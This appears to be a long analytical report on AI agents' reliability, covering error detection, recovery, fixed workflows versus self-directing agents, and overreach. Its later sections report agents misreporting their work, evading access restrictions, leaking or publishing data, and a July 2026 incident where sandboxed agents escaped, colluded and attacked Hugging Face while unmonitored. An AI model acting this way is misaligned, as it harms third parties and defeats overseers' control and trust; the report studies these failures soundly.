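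Before anyone can adapt to a problem, they have to notice it. Kraishan tested this by sabotaging the agents' tools once in each of 1,536 trials, out of 1,920 in total. In some trials, a tool timed out, disappeared, or rejected a request because a field had a new name, and each of these faults produced an error message. In others, the tool appeared to work but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60% or a list with an item missing.

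The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly, so the 58.8% probably includes some false alarms. The rates for the three faults with error messages were within a percentage point of one another, although the faults called for quite different responses, so the agents seem to have noticed the message itself.

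The forged version of the flood email would be a quiet failure of this kind, because no software marks it as an error. An agent that handles a crashed supplier database well might still fail to notice the forgery. This supports Woods's warning more than GitHub Next's optimism, since each of GitHub Next's three examples begins with an error message or a missing file.

Agents do catch some failures that raise no error. In one of Roig's tasks, Maverick usually guessed that a column was called "age" when its real name was "AGE_YRS". Because it had written its program to tolerate missing columns, the program reported an average age of 0.0 instead of raising an error. The agent then read back its answer, recognised that customers can't have an average age of zero, looked up the real column name and corrected the program. A wrong but plausible average, such as 43, would have been much harder to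 catch.

Using reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act, was one of two obvious remedies that did not help in Kraishan's tests. These models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same three families, and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They recovered about equally often. Three pairs of models are too few to generalize to all reasoning models, and the effect was clearest in one family. But the results show that an agent can change course more readily without being any better at seeing when it should.

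The other remedy was an instruction telling the agent to check after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. This made no measurable difference in the one pair of models Kraishan tried it on. In earlier research he cites, a short warning did help models spot wrong outputs, but those models were judging one output at a time. An agent in the middle of a long task may need other software or a person to check important values.

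Kraishan could count a problem as noticed only if the agent mentioned it, so his figures may leave out problems that agents noticed but didn't mention. The six models he tested don't include the newest ones in the Princeton study, which may do better.

### Recovering from errors

Agents most resemble the resourceful workers of Safety-II when they recover from errors. In the general sample of runs in *Harness-Bench*, agents recovered after 89.8% of tool errors. Of 1,400 runs that earned full marks, 403 contained an error, so a rule that stopped agents at their first error would have prevented more than a quarter of those successes.

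Roig goes further and claims that recovering from errors, rather than getting things right the first time, best predicts whether an agent succeeds. He read 900 records of runs by hand, 30 for each combination of three models and ten tasks. In the customer-records task, Maverick made and corrected an error in 21 of its 22 successful runs. The claim is plausible, but Roig did not test it statistically, and it is partly true by definition, because a run with a serious error can only succeed if the agent recovers. He also works for the company that makes the benchmark. All three models date from 2025, and none was among the strongest closed models even then.

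Kraishan's comparison of two DeepSeek models is more informative. V3 and V3.1 have the same architecture, but V3.1 had more training that rewards successful action, and it did far better. He also cites a study in which training on tool failures raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. Recovery seems to be a skill that developers can teach, so older results may soon understate what agents can do.

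Recovery rates are lower when the mistakes are harder to see. *When to Intervene?* (2026) covers 1,403 errors by agents that browsed the web or edited documents through ordinary screens. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or just over half. On a screen, a click in the wrong place often produces no error message, which may explain much of the gap between this figure and the one in *Harness-Bench*. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no sign of recognising the error, so it may have recovered by luck.

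Agents that fail to recover from an error often keep trying. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) sorts failed runs by what the agent did after its first tool error. In 48.6% of them, the agent kept using tools intensively without success, and in 26.7% it gave up early or returned an invalid answer. A designer might want to interrupt an agent that is getting nowhere, but it is hard to tell futile persistence from sensible persistence. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), software monitored 1,080 runs and raised 1,841 alarms about agents that seemed stuck on a failing strategy. A second check rejected 700 of those alarms and upheld 1,134. The agent dropped the strategy after 715 of the upheld alarms.

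An agent may also fix the immediate error and still not finish the job. In a *Harness-Bench* task about recovering a certificate, one agent eventually got its tools working and queried the right database, but never wrote the required plan and left six required files missing. A run can also end in the expected state and still give the user wrong information. Kraishan found that runs with a corrupted value ended in the expected state about as often as runs without one, and only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. But a wrong value that the agent had only read could still appear in its report to the user, so the manager would have the wrong figure even though the supplier's record was intact.

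### Answering for the result

A clerk who is unsure about a payment has a reason to phone and check, because she knows she will have to explain it to her manager if she pays a thief. An agent has no job or reputation to lose, and the company has to answer for whatever the agent does. The company can do so only if the agent reports honestly on its work and says when it is unsure.

The evidence on honesty gives some cause for concern. When Kraishan's agents missed a wrong value, they sometimes smoothed over the inconsistency in their report to the user. Roig describes a run in which the agent left a required decimal point out of a file, then told the user that the file contained it. The error was trivial, but anyone who relied on the agent's account would have had no reason to open the file.

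Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after every task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. The newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But they weren't reliably better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some of the latest models were worse at this on the GAIA tasks. This second ability matters more to a manager. If an agent processes nine invoices in ten correctly and always reports 90% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help her find the wrong one.

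People who have to take over from an agent also need to know what it has been doing. Woods describes a 2025 study by Rayo and colleagues, who re-examined 18 aviation incidents and accidents to see how automation had helped or hindered. Some automated systems had compensated for faults in others, which put the aircraft into unusual states that the crew found even harder to recover from. An invoice agent could similarly work around a failing supplier database for weeks without telling anyone. Each workaround would count as a success, and the staff would learn of the fault only when the workarounds stopped working.

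Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to be more reliable the less closely people check its work. The newest models in their study broke rules far less often than older ones, and most violations did little harm. But the most common violation in the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund, which would worry an accounts department. An agent that gets 90% of its tasks right and fails unpredictably on the rest may be very useful to a clerk who reviews each payment before it goes out, but it would be a poor choice to make the payments alone.

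## Do fixed workflows or self-directing agents do better on the same task?

Researchers have compared fixed workflows with self-directing agents on travel planning, old business software and office procedures, and neither does better on all of them. Fixed workflows have done best where an expert already knew the steps and rules and wrote them in code. Self-directing agents have done better than workflows that a model had to write for itself. Several of the comparisons were also set up in ways that favour one side, so the scores mean little without details of the setup.

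### Planning trips with the rules in code

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest wins for a fixed workflow. In this system from Alibaba, an expert writes the procedure as an ordinary program, called a blueprint, and an engine runs it, so the model never chooses the next step. When the program needs a judgement, such as which restaurant best suits a traveller, it calls the model, checks the format of the answer and carries on.

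The team tested the system on TravelPlanner, a benchmark that involves searching databases of transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writing an itinerary. Each request includes explicit requirements, such as a budget or a type of food. The plan must also follow unstated common-sense rules. For example, the trip must end in the city where it began, no restaurant may appear twice, and each stay must meet the hotel's minimum number of nights. A plan passes only if it satisfies every requirement and rule.

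With Claude Sonnet 4 as the model, the blueprint passed 35.56% of the time. ATLAS, a Google system in which several agents share the searching, planning and checking, passed 18.00%, and a single self-directing agent passed 10.40%. The blueprint's lead over ATLAS came entirely from the common-sense rules. It met all of them in 54.44% of its plans, compared with 31.00% for ATLAS. ATLAS did slightly better on the traveller's explicit requirements, with 42.00% to the blueprint's 38.89%.

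This pattern makes sense because the programmers had written the common-sense rules into the code. To avoid repeats, for instance, the program keeps a list of restaurants already in the plan and removes them from the options it gives the model. But the benchmark's scoring software checks these same rules, so the main comparison was between a system with the scoring rules built in and rivals that had to work out many of them.

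Qiu and colleagues tested this objection by pasting all 13 rules into the rivals' instructions and rerunning 100 tasks. The blueprint scored 37.20, ATLAS 24.50 and the single agent 17.00. They conclude that giving an agent a rule is not the same as making the rule impossible to break, since an agent told "never repeat a restaurant" must still apply the rule each time it picks one.

The conclusion is plausible, but the figures behind it are hard to trust. Qiu and colleagues describe the score in the rerun as the average share of rules and requirements that a plan satisfies. By that measure, the blueprint's results in the main test would come to about 71, not 37. They also say that they used the benchmark's 1,000 test tasks, but no whole number of passes in 1,000 gives the headline figure of 35.56%. That figure matches 64 out of 180, and the benchmark's separate validation set has 180 tasks.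 The 18.00% for ATLAS doesn't fit 180 tasks, so the two systems may have been tested on different tasks.

The experiment also doesn't show whether coded rules or a fixed order of steps made the difference. The blueprint had both, while the other systems had rules in their instructions and chose their own steps. The most informative comparison would have been with an agent that chose its own steps but used a booking tool that rejected repeated restaurants.

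One of the team's examples suggests that much of the blueprint's benefit comes from blocking unsafe actions. When a server runs out of memory, Alibaba's engineers copy its memory to find the cause, which briefly freezes the server. The blueprint blocks the copy until the server has stopped handling customers' traffic. Before the engineers added this check, about six incidents a quarter involved a copy from a live server, and afterwards none did. The check is a boundary constraint on a single action, and a designer could add it just as easily to a self-directing agent's tool.

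The size of the lead also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the blueprint reached 40.00% and ATLAS 35.00%, a gap of five points instead of nearly 18.

### Does control flow belong in code?

Qiu and colleagues recommend blueprints for well-defined procedures. *LLM-as-Code* argues more generally that developers should never leave known loops and branches to a model. Suppose a system has to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A three-line loop visits every page once, whereas a model directing the job might fetch the first page twice, miss the fifth, or start the report too early. The paper calls putting the model in charge a "category error", because the model samples each decision from a probability distribution while the job needs exact repetition.

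Part of the argument is that errors compound. If a model makes n decisions in a run and gets each one right with probability p, the chance of a run without mistakes is pⁿ, assuming that mistakes are independent and the agent never repairs them. At 99% accuracy per decision, an agent would get through 50 decisions without a mistake about 61% of the time.

A better model makes this argument much weaker. At 99.9% accuracy the figure rises to 95%, and at 99.99% it rises to 99.5%. Longer tasks would bring the problem back, but for a task of fixed length the problem could become negligible. The formula also overstates the harm from mistakes that agents notice and correct, as they often do after an error message. It is more accurate for mistakes that go unnoticed, such as leaving out the fifth page.

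A self-directing agent also has to read a lot of text, because it usually rereads its whole history before each decision. If every step adds k tokens (the small units of text that models process), n steps require reading about kn²/2 tokens. Fifty steps of 1,000 tokens each require reading about 1.3 million. Models also tend to reason less well over long histories. Better models may fix that weakness, but processing all those tokens would still cost money.

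The paper's remedy is to have each finished subtask pass back only a short summary. Software around a self-directing agent can also shorten its history, so this isn't a reason to take the decisions away from the model. In either design, a summary can leave out details that later steps need. For example, if the summary of a failed query to the supplier doesn't mention that the phone line was dead, a later step may treat the silence as a refusal.

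The argument about guarantees would still hold however much models improved. A loop in code runs exactly eight times, and an auditor can confirm before the first invoice arrives that no payment happens without a matching order. If a model controls the workflow, the company can only collect evidence that the check happens. After 10,000 runs in which the model never skipped the check, the company could be 95% confident that the model skips it in fewer than about one in 3,300 runs. That may be good enough for sending reminders but not for paying people the company doesn't know.

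The guarantee covers only what the programmer wrote, though. Code can't ensure that the eight summaries are accurate or that eight was the right number of pages. A fixed workflow might take the wrong branch every time it processes the flooded supplier's invoice.

*LLM-as-Code* accepts that a model may be the better guide in exploratory work with no known structure. The remaining claim, that developers should write down the structure they already know, is more modest but sensible. It also leaves open who writes the code, since a self-directing agent can write the three-line loop itself and run it. The paper objects that a plan from a model is still sampled and may be wrong. This is true, but somebody can inspect or test the loop before it runs, which is impossible with a decision the agent hasn't made yet.

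The paper's experimental evidence is weaker than its reasoning. The developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a system that operates a computer through the screen, with code controlling the loop. It completed 86.8% of its tasks from the OSWorld benchmark in at most 15 steps, while the benchmark's public leaderboard lists 72.1% for the same model with up to 100 steps. But the developers tested only the three kinds of task their system was built for, and they took the 72.1% figure from the leaderboard instead of running the comparison themselves. Differences in prompts and tools could explain much of the gap.

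### Changing only who controls the steps

The tests on travel planning and computer use changed several things at once. Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, changed only whether a fixed workflow or the model controlled the steps, and used models from late 2025. COBOL is an old programming language that banks and governments still depend on, though few programmers now know it well. The task was to translate COBOL programs of about 1,200 lines each into Python. Each program came with tests to check whether the translation behaved like the original.

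In the fixed version, software applied, validated and tested the model's code in a set order and retried by set rules. In the other version, the model chose the tools and their order, and decided when to retry and when to stop. Everything else was the same, including the prompts and six general tools for jobs such as reading files and running commands. Each pair of figures in the table below gives the fixed workflow first, then the agent.

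| Model | Test cases correct, on average | Runs that passed every test | Test cases correct in the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% / 96.4% | 90.2% / 91.8% | 95.3% / 94.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 96.9% / 96.4% | 91.0% / 93.7% | 95.6% / 95.1% |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | 96.1% / 95.8% | 87.2% / 90.6% | 94.3% / 93.4% |

The agent produced a fully working program more often, but its failures were slightly worse. To a bank, a payroll program that passes 95.3% of its tests is about as useless as one that passes 94.9%. If the bank tests every translation before using it, the middle column matters most, and the agent did better there with all three models. Lwin and Kumar instead emphasize that the fixed workflow was steadier.

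The agent used up to 3.5 times as many tokens as the fixed workflow. For programs that read and write files in sequence, a successful translation cost more than $140 with the agent and about $40 with the fixed workflow. The bank could therefore run the fixed workflow three times for less than the price of one agent run and keep whichever translation passed. If failures were independent, two attempts at a 90.2% success rate would produce at least one working program 99% of the time. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a program that the workflow fails to translate once may well fail again.

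This calculation works only because the tests show which translations are good. Lwin and Kumar warn that fixed workflows may lose some of their advantage where tests are weak or missing. They also note that real COBOL systems depend on databases and other software that the test programs lack.

### Workflows that a model writes in advance

*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that designed the fixed workflow themselves, unlike the models in those tests. It collected 650 office procedures that companies might automate with services such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce. For each one, a model either wrote a complete workflow before seeing any cases, or worked as a self-directing agent that chose each action after seeing the result of the last. Both versions had the same 64 tools and the same 3,220 cases, some of which contained errors.

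The self-directing agent did better with every model. Its lead was 40.67 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15.12 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.53 with Claude Opus 5, the last two in their reasoning modes. From one generation to the next, the lead narrowed for the Qwen and GPT models but widened for Gemma, Llama and GLM.

The workflows failed mostly because of basic errors, so this result conflicts less with *LLM-as-Code* than it first appears to. Many wouldn't run at all because the model had called a tool with the wrong kind of input or referred incorrectly to the result of an earlier step. GLM-5.2's workflows produced nothing to score in 61.34% of cases, compared with 19.16% for Claude Opus 5 without its reasoning mode and 6.21% with it. An agent that works step by step can copy a customer number from the result in front of it, but a model writing a workflow has to specify beforehand where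 that number will be.

Liu and colleagues tried several remedies. When six models built their workflows piece by piece, with software checking each addition, the average score rose by 9.98 points. When eight models could see how their workflows had run and revise them, the average gain was 6.18 points. In a closer analysis of three of the eight, about 93% of the combined gain came from repairing invalid workflows. These three models got about three-quarters of the benefit when they saw only the errors that software could find without running anything. Part of the agent's lead therefore comes from timely error messages, which a designer can supply without handing over control.

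Liu and colleagues showed six models the actual inputs before they wrote their workflows, and the average score fell slightly, by 0.18 points. For the invoice process, this would be like showing the model each invoice but still making it commit to every step in advance. The agent's advantage must therefore come from seeing results along the way, deciding one step at a time, or both, but the experiment can't separate these.

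These results are not evidence against workflows that people write. The benchmark's procedures came from existing automated workflows, and running those workflows produced the correct answers. A competent person had already automated every task, and the best agents still fell well short of matching those workflows. Liu's team includes employees of Workato, which sells workflow automation, so the result in favour of agents at least doesn't help promote its business.

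### Clutter and interruptions

Most companies have their procedures as written instructions rather than code, and hope that an agent will follow them. In *SOP-Bench*, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested at Amazon how well agents do this, using 1,811 tasks from ten industries, including patient registration and classifying dangerous goods. They added clutter like that found in real manuals, such as background information, outdated alternatives and tools that looked relevant but weren't needed.

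An agent that simply called tools completed 27% of the tasks, and one that wrote out its reasoning between actions completed 48%. The comparison did not include a fixed workflow, and agents have improved since mid-2025. A more lasting finding is that agents with many more tools than the task required used a wrong one nearly every time.

This suggests that removing tools would help, much as Roig's agents would have done better without irrelevant tables in their database. But Nandi and colleagues didn't test the same task with fewer tools. The two procedures with the most tools (26 and 25) were also among those that human experts rated hardest, so the number of tools may not be the only cause of the poor results. Even if removing tools does help, that doesn't show that fixed workflows are better, because an agent with five tools instead of 25 can still choose its own steps.

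Other benchmarks test procedure-following more narrowly. *SOPBench* (2025), a separate project despite its name, uses software to check whether agents follow the required routines and constraints in five fields, whereas most earlier tests of tool use checked only whether the agent finished the job. *SOP-Agent* (2025) reports very high scores on customer-service procedures, but its developers left out loops and used only tools that need no inputs. The test therefore leaves out much of the difficulty, since inputs were the main cause of failure for the workflows in *AgentOrch*.

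A customer may also not follow the procedure. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who stops halfway through booking a hospital appointment to ask about a symptom. In a fixed workflow, programmers have to add a way out of the booking, and a way back, at every point where she might ask. An agent with only written instructions can answer her easily, but it may tell her she has an appointment when it never booked one.

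Shi and colleagues built a compromise at the Chinese company Tencent. Each action has preconditions, so the agent must check the hospital and then the department before it can search for an appointment. Before each decision, software lists the unavailable actions for the agent. If the agent chooses one, the software blocks the action and returns the reason. Within those limits, the agent may answer questions, go back a step or start again with another hospital.

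Shi and colleagues tested their system by adding three kinds of disruption to conversations based on 56 workflows: customers changed their minds, skipped or repeated steps, and avoided the question. Language models played the customers. The researchers report that the system both kept to the workflows and dealt with the disruptions. They were judging their own design, and simulated customers may be easier to handle than real ones. But unlike most of the other comparisons, their test includes the situations in which freedom is supposed to be useful.

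### What tips the balance

A fixed workflow can benefit greatly when its designer knows the structure of the task in advance. Qiu and colleagues also tested both designs on two benchmarks set in simulated text worlds. In ALFWorld, the tasks are household jobs, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and nearly all of them follow one of a few patterns. The blueprint completed 97.0% of the tasks, compared with 91.0% for a self-directing agent on the same model. Agents that could reflect on a failure and try up to three times reached 95.5%. In ScienceWorld, some experiments require discoveries that can't be written into a procedure in advance, and both designs failed on growing plants and on genetics.

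Qiu and colleagues' results don't quite support their inference that blueprints help more when the work is better defined. The blueprint's lead was larger in ScienceWorld, at 17 tasks to 13, than in ALFWorld, though with only 30 tasks the difference could easily be luck. In ALFWorld, the agent was already doing so well that the blueprint had little room to improve on it.

*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* shows how a fixed sequence of steps can use the unusually clear structure of customs classification. A model asked to classify a sticky plastic film for phone screens in a single step will often choose "other articles of plastics". One stage of the workflow loads the notes for the relevant chapter, which point to a more specific heading for self-adhesive film. With Qwen3.6-plus, the workflow found the right six-digit code for 64.2% of 632 products.

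This doesn't show that the workflow beats an agent, because its developers didn't run an agent on the same model. They cite a score of 46.8% for the best agent in earlier work, but that was for ten-digit codes, which are harder to get right. Their error analysis also shows a drawback of the fixed order. In 35 of 158 mistakes at the four-digit level, the search stage never found the correct heading, and the workflow couldn't go back and search again. A self-directing agent might have noticed that none of the candidates fitted and tried other search terms.

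Agents should have an advantage when something unexpected happens, but few of these tests include surprises that matter. The cases in *AgentOrch* include only errors that the original workflow could handle, and TravelPlanner has no airline strikes. A company can learn a lot from such benchmarks if its work resembles the first invoice, but much less if it resembles the second, where the supplier is under water and following the procedure doesn't help.

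Scoring can also hide good solutions. In *AgentOrch*, part of the main score depends on using the same tools in the same order as the original workflow, so an agent that finds a better route loses marks. That can't explain the agents' lead, since it would more often count against them. On a stricter measure that counts only correct results, GLM-5.2 scored 48.20% when acting as an agent and 8.57% when writing a workflow. The main score may well understate how good the agents were, just as the airline test failed Claude Opus 4.5 for finding a permitted upgrade.

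Answer keys can be wrong too. The tariff system's developers reviewed the 226 cases in which it disagreed with the benchmark's six-digit code. Another language model gave a first opinion, and a customs expert confirmed or overruled it. They found the system's code better supported by the rules in 96 cases and clearly preferred the benchmark's in only 34. Most of the rest were borderline. Crediting the 96 would raise the score from 64.2% to about 79%. The developers had an interest in that result, and they didn't check the cases where the system and the benchmark agreed, so their review could only improve the score. Still, differences of a few points between designs mean little if so many of the answers are in dispute.

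Fixed workflows are nearly always cheaper to run. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), which proposes turning successful agent runs into code over time, puts agent-led work at 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, coded steps that call a model only for interpretation at 1,000 to 5,000, and pure code at zero. In *AgentOrch*, the agents called the model 23.2 times as often as the model-written workflows did, with about five cases per procedure. The ratio would be far larger for a company with 5,000 cases per procedure, because an agent calls the model again for every case, while a workflow needs no more calls once the model has written it.

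Writing a workflow also takes work, though perhaps less than it used to. The blueprints that Qiu and colleagues describe range from 87 to 332 lines of code. Their colleagues wrote 53 workflows with a model's help, and more than 90% passed a basic test within five rounds of discussion. The harder cases included business rules that contradicted each other. Somebody had to resolve those contradictions before any program could follow the rules, whereas using an agent wouldn't have forced anyone to notice them.

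If a workflow costs W to write and saves s per run compared with an agent, it pays for itself after W/s runs, provided it works as well as the agent. For the most expensive COBOL translations, where the difference is $100 per program, a workflow that cost $5,000 to write would pay for itself after 50 programs. A workflow for an invoice that arrives once in ten years because of a flood would run too rarely to recover its cost.

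| Study | Task | Which did better | Conditions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Travel plans | Fixed workflow, 35.56% to 18.00% | Experts had coded the benchmark's rules; the systems may have faced different tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Simulated household jobs | Fixed workflow, 97.0% to 91.0% | Nearly all tasks followed a few patterns | Claude Sonnet 4 |
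| *LLM-as-Code* | Operating a computer | Loop in code, 86.8% to 72.1% | Three chosen kinds of task; rival's score from a leaderboard | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Lwin and Kumar | Translating COBOL | Agent on fully working programs; fixed workflow on worst runs and cost | Only control of the steps differed; automatic tests available | Three models from late 2025 |
| Liu and colleagues | Office procedures | Agent, by 40.67 points with the oldest model and 8.53 with the strongest | A model wrote the workflow in advance; people had already automated every task | GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 5 |
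| Shi and colleagues | Customer conversations with disruptions | Agent within coded preconditions, by its developers' account | Simulated customers who departed from the procedure | Models available by early 2025 |
| *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* | Customs codes | No winner | No agent ran on the same model; many answers in dispute | Qwen3.6-plus |

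## What goes wrong with too much latitude, and what with too much constraint?

When a procedure no longer fits the situation, both following it and departing from it can end badly. A clerk who waits ten days to register the flooded supplier's sister firm may stop the packing line, but one who pays at once may pay a thief. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, names the two errors in this double bind. A failure to adapt is keeping to a procedure that no longer fits, and a failed adaptation is departing from one with a bad result.

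### Sticking to the procedure

Dekker's main example is the crash of Swissair Flight 111 near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. The crew smelled burning and then saw smoke in the cockpit. The co-pilot, who was flying, preferred a rapid descent and suggested dumping fuel early so the aircraft wouldn't be too heavy to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on going through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about fuel. The fire grew until nobody could control the aircraft, and all 229 people on board died.

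Dekker says the crew didn't know how badly damaged the aircraft was, how long they had, or whether they could land without dumping fuel. A faster descent might also have failed, so we can't conclude that the captain should have listened to his co-pilot. Dekker's contrast between the two pilots comes from a newspaper article published months after the crash, and may be neater than what happened in the cockpit.

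In the Mann Gulch fire of 1949, the firefighters' organisation required them to carry their tools everywhere, and by Dekker's account those who died were the ones who kept to that rule. The rule was sensible on most days, since firefighters need tools to fight a fire, but it was a bad one for people who had to run for their lives and would have lost almost nothing by dropping a shovel.

After an accident, managers often demand stricter compliance. When American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, for example, headquarters sent out several inches of new rules to "absolutely guarantee" that it would never happen again. Dekker argues that such pressure reduces failed adaptations but makes people more likely not to adapt when they should. People who expect punishment for departing from a procedure wait for stronger evidence that they need to, and a crew with a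 fire on board may not have time to collect it. Giving people more freedom without more skill leads them to make more adaptations that fail.

Dekker also warns against reading too much into the violations that investigators find after an accident. One study for an aircraft manufacturer identified deviations from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. But crews may deviate just as often on safe flights. If crews skipped a step on 80% of the flights that crashed and on 80% of those that landed safely, the skipped steps wouldn't help to explain the crashes. Investigators can only find out by looking at safe flights too, as Safety-II recommends.

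Some violations may still be deadly, and a count that lumps them all together could hide these among many trivial ones. Dekker gives no figures of his own, but his warning applies to AI agents too. If a company reads only the records of failed runs, it will find many departures from instructions but won't know how many successful runs also had them.

### A worked example

Suppose a company gives its agent 1,000 invoices, and 50 of them need a departure from the procedure. The company can set the agent to depart only when the case for doing so looks very strong, or also when the case looks weaker.

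| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Departs when it should (50 invoices) | 37% | 83% |
| Departs when it shouldn't (950 invoices) | 1% | 15% |
| Missed adaptations | 31.5 | 8.5 |
| Needless departures | 9.5 | 142.5 |

The loose setting avoids 23 missed adaptations but adds 133 needless departures. It is the better choice only if a missed adaptation does more than about 5.8 times (133/23) as much harm as a needless departure. If a needless departure is an extra phone call to the warehouse and a missed adaptation stops the packing line, the company should choose the loose setting. If a needless departure means sending money to an unconfirmed bank account, the company should probably choose the strict one.

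The answer also depends on how often the procedure doesn't fit. If 200 of the 1,000 invoices required departing from it, the break-even ratio would fall from 5.8 to about 1.2. If only five did, the ratio would rise to about 61.

The agent's judgement is equally good under both settings. The figures come from signal detection theory, a standard way of modelling decisions based on uncertain evidence. In this model, the agent roughly scores how badly the procedure fits each invoice, and departs from the procedure if the score is above a threshold. Invoices that need a departure score two standard deviations higher on average than those that don't, but the scores overlap, so raising the threshold means more missed adaptations and lowering it means more needless departures.

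Better judgement can reduce both errors. Suppose better information or training increased the difference to three standard deviations. The agent could then depart in about 70% of the cases that need it and 0.7% of the others, leaving 15 missed adaptations and about seven needless departures. Both figures are lower than under the strict setting. A stricter rule can't reduce both errors, because it only moves the threshold.

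The example favors the loose setting in one way, since it assumes that every necessary departure succeeds. An agent may be right that the procedure doesn't fit the flooded supplier and still choose a bad alternative. If a fifth of the necessary departures failed, each doing as much harm as not adapting, the break-even ratio would rise to about 7.2.

Dekker's remedy is to develop people's skill at adapting. He cites research on how airline pilots drop some tasks when overloaded. Airlines could decide which tasks are safest to drop and train pilots to drop those first. But he admits that in general it was still unclear how to teach people to adapt well.

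### When agents go too far

Most known failures from too much latitude are fairly mundane. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Roig's agents made much the same mistake when they replaced a missing company with one that had a similar name.

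Anthropic calls an agent overeager when it understands what the user wants and tries to help, but takes more initiative than the user would approve. The skill that lets agents recover from errors can make this worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. GitHub Next admires agents for trying another approach after an error message, and this is often useful, but here it would have leaked the report if separate software hadn't blocked the attempt.

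Agents that work for longer have more opportunities to go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work by itself for very long periods. During a test, it found a better way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, and posted its result publicly.

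Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up on that part of the task. Giving up was the right result in this case, though it might have looked like a weakness. The newer model's mistake was to treat a restriction as one more obstacle to finishing the job. Its technical work was not at fault. Other participants used its method, and several later records on the benchmark cite it.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added software that monitors whole sessions, because a series of steps can lead to something nobody would approve even if each step looks acceptable. The company says the first version of these safeguards was "deliberately conservative" and that it has since adjusted them to interrupt less, which is a change to the threshold for interrupting the agent. OpenAI also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained it to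 remember them better. This is closer to improving the agent's judgement, and it may reduce overreach without making the agent more cautious.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, during tests of how well OpenAI's models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were supposed to be isolated from the internet but got out, compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

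OpenAI let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to have no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The agents had a great deal of latitude to choose their own steps, and the ones that drove the incident used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning. OpenAI had not applied several safeguards that it uses in its products, and its usual software for monitoring agents' reasoning wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI calculates that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

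Many of the agents also had tasks that nobody could complete. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky approaches. METR quotes agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. In OpenAI's account, one agent paused because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems, but carried on after another agent told it to. Other agents refused to take part.

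The two investigations reached different conclusions about the main motive. OpenAI says a main reason was that agents were trying to cheat by looking up solutions. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but expected the software to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the software didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

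METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, but METR says its report omits nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The two accounts still agree on the points that matter most to a designer, including the impossible tasks and the agents' persistence.

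The incident had causes besides latitude. The agents had a strict boundary, but OpenAI failed to enforce it. A fixed workflow would have prevented the attack, but it would also have defeated the test's purpose of finding out what the models could do. Like the clerk whose manual allows too few responses, the agents also lacked what OpenAI calls a "safe exit" from a task they couldn't do. OpenAI now wants its training to reward models for correctly recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping.

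The incident is also weak evidence of how often ordinary agents go this far. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and most never joined the exchange of messages. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test, it found that giving models ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise OpenAI's systems.

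### Persistence and overreach

OpenAI's difficulties with GPT-6.1 Astra look very much like Dekker's double bind. The company shelved the model's planned release in September 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal interview, reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before it finished a task, but worse at staying within the limits users set. It could carry on without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

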